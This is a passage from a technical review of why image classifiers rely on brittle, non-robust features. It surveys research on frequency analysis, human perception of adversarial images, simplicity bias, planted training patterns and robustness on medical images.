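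In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, where guessing gives about 0.1%, a network scored above 50% on high-pass images, which keep only fine detail and whose content is nearly invisible unless amplified. Another network scored above 30% on low-pass images, which look like blobs of colour. Fine detail therefore predicts the label even though people can hardly see it. Yin and colleagues thought it likely that such patterns were related to the useful features Ilyas and colleagues found in perturbed images.

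### Why fine detail is only part of the answer

Non-robust features do not seem to be simply high frequencies, because a network made less sensitive to high frequencies remained vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues noticed that the first-layer filters of adversarially trained networks vary smoothly from one pixel to the next, which makes them respond less to fine detail. They smoothed the filters of a standard CIFAR-10 network by adding the surrounding weights to each weight. Accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack.

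For similar reasons, JPEG compression has repeatedly failed as a defence, even though it discards fine detail. Yin and colleagues added waves of one frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images and found that a standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who can't use the high frequencies can therefore use the middle ones. PGD perturbations against the standard network were spread fairly evenly across the frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, as natural images are.

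The frequencies at which networks are most vulnerable also depend on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, limited attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against standard networks and low-frequency attacks against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet, PGD attacks on a standard network already concentrated on low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training did not reverse the pattern. People could not see the low-frequency perturbations on these larger images.

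In the same paper, Maiya and colleagues measured how much networks need low frequencies. They randomly removed 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the range from the training images. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% for CIFAR-10, 10% for TinyImageNet and 35% for ImageNet.

Part of this contrast may come from resolution. The finest wave a CIFAR-10 image can hold repeats 16 times across the picture. An ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide can hold waves with up to 112 repeats, so 16 repeats is a fairly low frequency there. However, Maiya and colleagues found similar results at different image sizes and attribute the contrast to the datasets themselves.

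In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), researchers swapped frequency bands between natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Most of the attacks' effect came from the middle and high frequencies for standard networks, and from the low and middle frequencies for robust ones. "High-frequency" therefore fairly describes what attacks change in small images when the network has had standard training, but not non-robust features in general.

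A pattern's frequency also doesn't determine whether the pattern is part of the pictured object. For example, a cat's whiskers and the marks left by file compression can both consist of high frequencies.

### Small parts of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, addressed this question by dividing features into three types:

- **Type A** features are robust and respond to patterns people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
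- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those same patterns, such as the texture of the dog's nose.
- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible patterns.

A small part of a visible pattern can look meaningless on its own, so a perturbation that changes only such parts may look like noise. Springer and colleagues proposed that standard networks use many such parts as features, and that dataset artefacts are not the only source of adversarial examples.

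To test this, they trained networks on non-robust features and tested them on images meant to contain only robust ones. They built the training sets in the same way as D_rand (random targets) and D_det (fixed rule), and used an adversarially trained network to robustify the test images. If the non-robust features were separate artefacts, they would be missing from the robustified images, and a network that relied on them would do no better than chance.

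The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last four columns differ in the ℓ2 budget used to train the source network for the robustified images.

| Training set | Ordinary test images | Budget 1/16 | Budget 1/4 | Budget 1/2 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Fixed rule | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The network trained with random targets scored about twice the 10% expected from guessing. Robust feature leakage could explain part of that score, but it can't help a network trained with the fixed rule. Without features entangled with the visible patterns, that network should score below 10%. It scored above 10% every time, but only by one to four percentage points, and differences that small can vary between training runs.

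The gap looks larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where networks trained with the fixed rule scored 22% to 24% on the same kinds of robustified images. Springer and colleagues compare this with 11.1%, the score expected from guessing among nine equally common classes. But these are the classes of Restricted ImageNet, where dog images dominate, so 11.1% may be too low a baseline.

Robustified images still contain some non-robust features, which is a problem for the experiment but partly supports the hypothesis. If rebuilding a visible shape also brings back non-robust features, the two are entangled much as Springer and colleagues describe. However, some non-robust features could also enter the images because the source network is only partly robust.

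Entanglement may also help explain why attacks transfer better from adversarially trained networks than from standard ones. One network might recognise dogs by the texture of the nose and another by a different small part, while both respond to the whole dog. Springer and colleagues found that targeted adversarial examples made against a slightly robust ResNet-50, trained with a perturbation budget of about 1/16, fooled other architectures far more often than examples made against a standard ResNet-50.

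### Separating features inside a network

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to separate the two kinds of feature within a single network. They worked with adversarially trained networks and examined the channels of the last convolutional layer, each of which holds the responses of one filter. For each image, they added random noise η to the activations z and looked for the noise level σ of each channel that minimises

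L(z + σ·η, y) + β · KL

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label y, so it is low when the network classifies the image correctly despite the noise. The second term grows as the noise level moves away from the channel's natural variation, and β sets its weight. A channel counts as robust if its final noise variance exceeds the largest natural variance of any channel, and non-robust otherwise. The researchers then switched off one group of channels and classified the image with the other.

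The table gives the accuracy of a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.7% | 99.9% | 34.8% |
| Attacked with PGD | 44.7% | 99.4% | 20.6% |

The procedure behind the 99% figures uses the correct label to choose the channels for each image, so it can keep the channels that support the right answer and discard those that oppose it. This explains how part of the network can beat the whole by 20 percentage points even on clean images. The procedure cannot classify an image whose label is unknown, so the 99% figures do not show that the network contains an almost perfect robust classifier.

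The researchers also applied the procedure to attacked images. When PGD had fooled the VGG-16, the non-robust channels alone gave the same wrong label as the whole network 93.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 65.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. They concluded that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples. But if the procedure assigns the channels that support the correct label to the robust group, the remaining channels will tend to support the wrong one, so the method itself produces some of the agreement.

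Kim and colleagues generated images that activate each group of channels as strongly as possible, to see what the channels respond to. For attacked images, the pictures generated from the non-robust channels recognisably showed the wrong class, which seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues' view that people can't understand non-robust features. However, the method for generating the pictures suppresses high frequencies and favours patterns that survive small transformations, so it may have removed whatever would have looked like noise. The networks were also adversarially trained, which tends to make features easier for people to understand. Kim and colleagues also define "non-robust" differently from Ilyas and colleagues, and a channel that tolerates little noise inside the network is not necessarily one that a small change to the pixels can reverse.

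### Images on which a standard and a robust network disagree

Most of this work studies images altered by an attack. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that non-robust features can also mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, and called these features natural jammers. They sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by whether a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one (with an ℓ2 budget of 1) classified them correctly.

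| Standard network | Robust network | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Across 17 robust networks with different architectures and budgets, the share that only the robust network got right stayed between 3.1% and 5.3%. The share that only the standard network got right varied more, from 7.6% to 21.0%.

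The researchers then removed high frequencies from the images with low-pass filters and tested the standard network again. A strong filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on images that only the standard network had classified correctly. A weaker filter raised its accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on images that only the robust network had classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues inferred that high-frequency patterns had helped the standard network with the first group and misled it on the second.

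A useful feature could plausibly mislead a network sometimes, because it only has to match the label on average. But the way the researchers chose the images could also explain much of the recovery. The standard network was wrong on every image that only the robust network got right, so its accuracy on those images could only rise. If many of them lie close to a decision boundary, almost any small change will push some of them across it, whether or not the change removes a harmful feature.

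Several of the paper's own results fit this explanation. A barely noticeable change, cropping 2% from the images and enlarging them back to full size, moved 738 of the 2,140 images (about a third) out of the group that only the robust network got right, and moved 873 others in. Some of the 738 left because the robust network now failed, so the standard network recovered fewer than 738. The standard network also classified some of the images correctly when the researchers merely painted over a 2% border. The standard network's average confidence in its errors on this group was only 52%, compared with 66% for its correct answers on the images that only it got right.

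A good control would compare two standard networks that differ only in their starting weights. These networks would also disagree on some images, and filtering might correct just as many of the errors that one made and the other did not. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 31.8% is related to non-robust features.

The weaker filter also introduced more errors than it corrected. It made the standard network misclassify about 4,900 of the images that both networks had classified correctly, lowering its accuracy on them to 85.1%. It corrected about 680 of the images that only the robust network had got right.

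Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the harmful patterns cause errors on their own. They combined the high frequencies of an image that only the robust network had classified correctly with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the same wrong label as the first image in only 0.17% of cases, barely above the 0.1% expected from choosing among 1,000 labels at random. When the researchers split an image and recombined its own parts, the error remained 99.9% of the time, so the splitting does not explain the low rate.

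They concluded that a high-frequency pattern misleads a network only when it lines up with the rest of the image, which they call spectral-spatial locking. This would fit the idea that non-robust features are parts of larger visible patterns, since the texture of a dog's nose may have little effect on a network when it appears away from its face. A simpler explanation is that the low frequencies caused many of the errors. After filtering, the standard network still misclassified 68.2% of the images that only the robust network had got right.

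### Guessing a network's label

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Buckner suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough to detect them, or that people may be unable to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. Each explanation could be true of some features and not of others.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people can work out how a network labels an image that looks like nonsense. Most of the experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and guessed which label was the network's. Later experiments made the choice harder. Another used handwritten digits altered so that a network classified them as different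 digits.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data. The table shows both the original measure, which is the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, and the average agreement reported in the reanalysis.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
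| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| What the network read an altered digit as | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

The first column makes agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 labels to choose from, a person who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counted as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the images.

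Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from simple cues such as colour. For example, it would seem to a person that a network labelled one image "volcano" because it contained a glowing orange curve. The researchers therefore offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since these can contain a similar shape. Across ten images with similarly matched alternatives, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had picked its label from 1,000 options with more than 99% confidence.

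So people can often see some of what a network responds to, but usually not enough to tell which class it will choose. Fooling images are weak evidence about non-robust features, because they contain large visible patterns and do not start from a photograph of something else. The digit experiment is somewhat better evidence, but its attack changed up to 14% of an image's pixels. Even with changes that large, people agreed with the network only slightly more often than chance.

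### Judging altered photographs

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten ImageNet networks that blurs the outer part of an image, much as the eye does. They then created perturbations that fooled all ten networks at once. They showed altered photographs to 38 participants, each for about 65 milliseconds and followed by a series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

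Any perturbation might cause mistakes simply by making the picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. This kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the image. The flipped perturbations changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. The table shows how many people were less accurate with the unflipped perturbation than in each of the other conditions.

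| Classes | Than with no perturbation | Than with a flipped one |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

In each group, about two-thirds of the people did worse with the proper perturbation than with the flipped one, whereas about half would have if alignment made no difference. Averaged over all trials, the difference between the two perturbations was highly significant for the pets and vegetables but borderline for the spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

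In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbation carried some information about that class that people could use. The bias was clear only when they answered quickly.

These perturbations were easily visible. The ℓ∞ budget was 32 brightness steps out of 255, and 40 in the test with no correct answer, compared with the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. Elsayed and colleagues noted that the attacks often disrupted edges and changed textures, which people can see. Attacking ten networks at once also favours patterns that many networks use, and those may be more robust than the patterns in an ordinary attack. The experiment therefore shows that people glancing at an image use some of the same features as networks, but not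 that they respond to the small perturbations used to define non-robust features.

In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested subtler perturbations without a time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and asked which looked more like one of those classes, such as a cat. People picked the version perturbed towards that class more often than chance, although neither picture looked like a cat. A forced choice can reveal a sensitivity too weak to affect how people normally name a picture. People can therefore detect patterns in at least some perturbations that seem meaningless to them, even if they give those patterns far less weight than networks do.

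## Why a network learns a brittle feature when a sturdier one is present

Standard training doesn't penalise a feature for being brittle. This explains why a network may use non-robust features, but not why it relies on them so heavily when the same image contains a clear shape. Sometimes the brittle feature is the better predictor, as in the model by Tsipras and colleagues. But networks also favour one feature over another when both predict the label equally well, and sometimes when the favoured one predicts it worse. To explain this, researchers have looked at which features networks learn most easily.

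### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They built artificial data with two kinds of coordinate. In a linear coordinate, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a 5-slab coordinate, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset had a linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates, each of which alone predicted the label perfectly.

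The researchers tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling the values of some coordinates among the examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab coordinates at once left the networks' predictions and confidence essentially unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear coordinate was missing.

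Shah and colleagues placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing every 0 with an automobile and every 1 with a truck. Networks with four standard architectures used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is less accurate. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while every 7-slab coordinate could predict all of them. Small fully connected networks still relied on the linear coordinate. They scored 94% to 95% on test data, and their accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled that coordinate.

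Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Their simplified data have a linear coordinate, a 3-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. This is probably because the slab coordinate produces almost no consistent gradient early in training. It is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so its average is the same for both classes.

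Relying on a single coordinate makes a network easier to attack. An attacker would have to change many coordinates to fool a classifier that combined them all, but only the linear coordinate to fool one that uses nothing else. Universal perturbations, which fool a network on many inputs at once, had 99.6% of their ℓ2 budget on the linear coordinate in the first dataset and 99.3% on the digit in the stacked images. Different architectures had nearly the same universal perturbation on the artificial data, which offers another explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

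However, a simple feature is not necessarily brittle. An MNIST digit is fairly robust at the perturbation budgets usual for CIFAR-10, so a network that uses the digit and ignores the truck is relying on the more robust part of the image. Simplicity bias would explain a preference for non-robust features only if they were usually simpler than robust ones. Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious features are simple, but they do not measure this in natural images. On their artificial data, adversarial training made networks somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but the networks still ignored all the complex ones.

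### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates a feature's predictivity, the probability that its sign matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's artificial data, each input contains a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c, written along two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

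The directions w have length 1, and the amplification α sets how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. The researchers fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and compared each network's reliance on the two features with that of the optimal classifier. Their measure of shortcut bias runs from −1 to 1, and one network they illustrate scored 0.53.

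When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In a test with 64 times the amplification and a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to create one.

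The paper also treats size as a form of availability. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable feature. A ResNet-18 classifying photographs of birds relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against a misleading background.

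For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the paper derives how predictivity and availability trade off. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. A network with ReLU units is more sensitive to the shortcut when

α_s · μ_s > α_c · μ_c

where μ is the distance of a feature's class mean from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. The shortcut therefore gains the advantage once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size, because the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative of the measure. The proof also replaces the exact formula for ReLU networks with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the features vary little within each class.

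Amplification alone cannot explain why a network prefers features that are brittle under ℓ2 attacks, because an attacker needs a larger ℓ2 perturbation to reverse a more amplified feature. Under an ℓ∞ budget, brittleness also depends on how the feature is spread across the image. A pattern that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, the same as a change of 0.43 in one value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can easily reverse the spread-out pattern, but can move the single value by only 0.03. A feature spread thinly over the whole image could therefore be both highly available and easy to reverse.

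### Strong but rare, weak but everywhere

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse how a network learns features of this kind. Each input in their model consists of many patches, and each class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v. These are vectors at right angles to each other, and each patch contains one of them plus random noise:

- robust patch = α · u + noise
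- non-robust patch = β · v + noise

Li and Li assume that α is much larger than β and that the attacker's budget ε is about equal to β or slightly larger, so an attack can erase v but only slightly weaken u. They also assume that there are so many non-robust patches that the sum of β³ over them is much larger than the sum of α³ over the robust patches. They motivate this with photographs, where a cat's ears fill only a few patches and most of the others look like noise to people.

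Either feature is enough to classify almost every clean input, so a network could reach nearly zero loss with u or v alone. Which of them it learns depends on gradient descent.

The network has two layers, and each of its filters is approximately A · u + B · v, where A and B start near zero. The activation function rises with the cube of its input when the input is small. Early in training, the two coefficients therefore grow at rates proportional to

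- for A: A² · (sum of α³ over the robust patches)
- for B: B² · (sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

B has the larger sum, so it grows faster, and its lead widens because its growth rate depends on its own square. Once B is large enough for the network to classify the training inputs correctly, the loss is close to zero and little gradient remains to increase A. The network has learned mainly v, so an attacker can fool it on almost any input by replacing v with the non-robust feature of another class.

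In a simulation, Li and Li used one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths were 8 for the robust patch and 15 for the non-robust ones, and under standard training the network mainly learned the non-robust features. The outcome depends on the balance between these sums. A robust patch of strength 2.5 would make them nearly equal, and one of strength 3 would raise the robust sum to 27, which would favour the robust feature.

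Adversarial training starts the same way, because the one-step attack in the model has little effect while the coefficients are small. As B grows, the attack becomes strong enough to cancel v completely, and B stops growing. But the attack can remove at most a fraction ε/α of u. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, this fraction is 0.6, so by the paper's formula A keeps growing at no less than 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its normal rate. A eventually overtakes B, a change that began after about 150 of the simulation's 1,000 epochs. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

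The proof covers only a two-layer network and a one-step attack, and it depends heavily on the assumption about density. To check the theory on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Li and Li rebuilt images to match the activations of either a standard or an adversarially trained network, and used them as examples of non-robust and robust features. New networks became more accurate on the first set than on the second during standard training, and the reverse happened during adversarial training. This agrees with the theory, but a standard network may be more accurate on images built to match another standard network for other reasons. The experiment also doesn't measure how many patches contain each kind of feature, so it cannot show that density causes the preference.

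### Planting a pattern in the training images

Researchers can test more directly whether networks prefer an invisible pattern by adding one themselves. Much of this work aims to protect personal photographs from being used to train networks without permission. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise δ that makes each training image easier to classify:

min over θ of E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

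The noise is optimized with the objective of adversarial training, except that the inner maximum is replaced by a minimum. This brings the loss close to zero, so little training signal remains for learning from the object in the picture. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images scored 19.93% on ordinary test images, compared with about 95% after normal training. Using one noise pattern per class, rather than one per image, lowered the score to 16.42%.

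Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what such methods have in common. The added noise was much easier to classify than the images. Linear classifiers trained on the noise alone fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the labels for five kinds of noise, while one trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves fitted only 49.9%.

Yu and colleagues then made noise without using any network or photograph. They drew random points in a separate cluster for each class and turned each point into a pattern of 8-by-8-pixel blocks. Adding these faint patterns to CIFAR-10 reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.69% to 13.54%. Without the blocks, the noise had little effect on networks trained with the usual random crops and flips.

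A pattern can have this effect without being linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested noise in which each pixel value depends on its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of the labels from this noise, fewer than from the photographs, yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with the noise added scored at chance on unaltered images. Convolutional filters easily detect such local patterns, so how easy a pattern is to learn depends on the architecture as well as the data.

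### A shortcut one pixel wide

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image of a class. For each class they searched all 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours for a change that was large and consistent across the class. After training on these images, a ResNet-18 was 15.56% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. When the researchers moved the altered pixels onto other training images, the network gave the label that matched the pixel 72.43% of the time.

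They also compared the pixel with error-minimising noise under different kinds of training. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Cutout hides a random square of each image, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts.

| Training | Unaltered images | Error-minimising noise | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| With Cutout | 94.77% | 25.83% | 61.68% |
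| With RandAugment | 94.91% | 51.66% | 71.18% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 82.72% | 83.02% | 11.08% |

Adversarial training removes the effect of the noise because the attacker's budget is as large as the noise. It does not remove the effect of the pixel, because an attacker who can change each value by only 8/255 cannot undo a change to an extreme colour. The pixel is therefore a robust feature under this budget, while the noise is non-robust. Standard training learns both in preference to the object, so ease of learning seems to matter more here than brittleness.

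### How planted patterns differ from natural ones

These experiments show that a network can learn an imperceptible pattern and largely neglect a clearly visible object. They do not show how often this happens with natural images, because the planted patterns are unusually reliable. Every training image contains one that matches its label. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the images unaltered, a network trained on the whole set reached 86.85% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the unaltered images alone.

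Natural non-robust features must also be less reliable or more complex than most of the planted patterns. If CIFAR-10 contained an invisible pattern as reliable and as linearly separable as those, a linear classifier would have learned it and fitted far more than 49.9% of the labels. A network is therefore less likely to learn one natural non-robust feature and stop there.

Another difference is that the planted pattern is missing from the test images. Yu and colleagues note that ordinary test images are out of distribution for a network trained on altered ones. The network would do well on an i.i.d. test, whose images would contain the pattern. A useful non-robust feature in natural data also appears in the usual test set, where it raises accuracy. Planted patterns are therefore shortcuts by design, whereas people might want the network to use a natural non-robust feature.

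The networks also make some use of the images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on altered images and retrained only the final layer on 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the best accuracy they obtained at any point in training.

| Source of the earlier layers | Accuracy after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 34.09% |
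| Error-minimising noise, separate for each image | 39.56% |
| One altered pixel | 47.70% |
| Noise that depends on neighbouring pixels | 58.73% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 69.99% |

Error-minimising noise left almost no useful features in the earlier layers, but several other methods left many. The adversarial perturbations are the closest to natural features because they contain patterns that networks use on ordinary images. Yu and colleagues found that training on such perturbed images with their correct labels gave a test accuracy of only 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on dog pictures with added cat patterns may connect those patterns with the label "dog" and then mislabel real cats. Retraining the final layer can correct such connections, which may explain why the accuracy recovered so well.

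### Injected features that break fast adversarial training

Planted features can also interfere with adversarial training. Running PGD at every training step is slow, so researchers sometimes use the one-step fast gradient sign method instead. This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy rises, then falls to zero within a few training steps, although the network still resists the one-step attack.

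Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused this collapse by adding a pattern v(y) for each class to the images:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Each pattern consists of broad areas of +1 and −1, so it changes every pixel value by β. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, one-step training collapses with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but not with 4/255 or 6/255. On the altered images, it also collapsed at these smaller budgets, but only when β was close to ε.

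An attacker's ability to change the patterns can explain this. Where two classes' patterns differ, they differ by 2β, so an attacker must change each value by β to reach the midpoint. If β is far below ε, the attacker can reverse the pattern, and adversarially trained networks don't use it. If β is far above ε, the pattern is enough for robust classification. If β is between these extremes, the pattern predicts the label perfectly on clean images, but a robust network must combine it with features of the original image.

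With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the network given standard training used only the injected pattern and performed at chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With PGD training, the network used both the pattern and the image. With one-step training, it also used both until about the eighth epoch, when training collapsed and the network began using only the pattern.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues traced the collapse to the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the image changes. Combining the two kinds of feature increased the curvature. The one-step attack relies on the loss being nearly linear, so it stopped finding harmful perturbations, and training then stopped penalising the network for relying on the easy pattern alone. PGD, which follows the curved loss in small steps, limited the curvature, so the network trained with it ended up with about a hundredth of the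 curvature of the one-step network.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers removed any component of each photograph that overlapped with the injected patterns, so that the network no longer had to separate the two. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any pattern strength or budget they tested.

Images without planted patterns also provide some evidence. Curvature rose in a similar way when one-step training collapsed on the original CIFAR-10. Removing the high frequencies from those images prevented the collapse at a budget of 8/255 and raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% achieved with PGD on the same filtered images. Because this experiment removes natural features instead of adding artificial ones, it is better evidence that features already in the photographs contribute to the collapse. However, robust accuracy remained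 at zero after filtering at a budget of 16/255, so high-frequency features cannot be the only cause.

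## What happens when the data or the training task changes

Even if a network learns a non-robust feature because it is easy to learn, the feature is a shortcut only if it fails somewhere the intended rule would still work. Attacks make non-robust features fail, but the attacker designs each image to cause that failure. Blur and noise are a fairer test because nobody designs them for a particular network. Researchers have also kept the images the same and changed the training task.

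### Medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the experiment with mislabelled perturbed images on five medical datasets: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each dataset, the researchers trained three networks with the same convolutional architecture. One had standard training on the original images. Another learned only from images that PGD had pushed towards random classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last had a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

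L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( prediction for x, prediction for x + δ )

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the attack moves the network's predicted probabilities away from those for the clean image. The weight β was 5. Because some classes were much more common than others, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

The network trained on perturbations alone scored 59.24% on ordinary PathMNIST images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Non-robust features therefore seem to predict the label in medical images as well as in photographs. The target labels were chosen at random, so slight changes to robust features could explain part of the PathMNIST score.

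The researchers then tested the networks on the same test images with added noise, blur, altered contrast, JPEG compression and similar damage.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, damaged | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, damaged | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The standard network did little better than guessing among OctMNIST's four classes on the damaged scans. Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points, but it raised accuracy on damaged images by 8 to 33 points on most of the datasets.

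PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. The adversarially trained network did not do best on the damaged X-rays, and the network trained on perturbations alone also did well on them. A feature that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore survive ordinary damage.

Adversarial training does more than make a network ignore non-robust features, and its other effects may explain some of the gains on the other datasets. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, added noise to images and found that the smooth first-layer filters of an adversarially trained AlexNet blocked most of it, while those of a standard AlexNet let it through. This filtering could make the network more accurate on noisy images, whatever features its later layers respond to.

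The gains may not extend to photographs either. Chen and colleagues took ImageNet photographs that a standard network and its adversarially trained counterpart had both classified correctly, and damaged them in 15 ways. Adversarial training raised AlexNet's average accuracy on the damaged images from 35.06% to 44.94%, but it lowered GoogLeNet's from 58.27% to 38.76% and ResNet-50's from 56.92% to 48.80%.

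The medical networks trained on perturbations alone provide more direct evidence, since they had little besides the perturbations to learn from. Damaging the images reduced their accuracy to slightly above chance on most datasets. Their features failed under a change that left the class the same, which is one condition for a shortcut. But people might still want a network to use those features, since blur can erase a faint, genuine sign of disease as well as a scanner mark.

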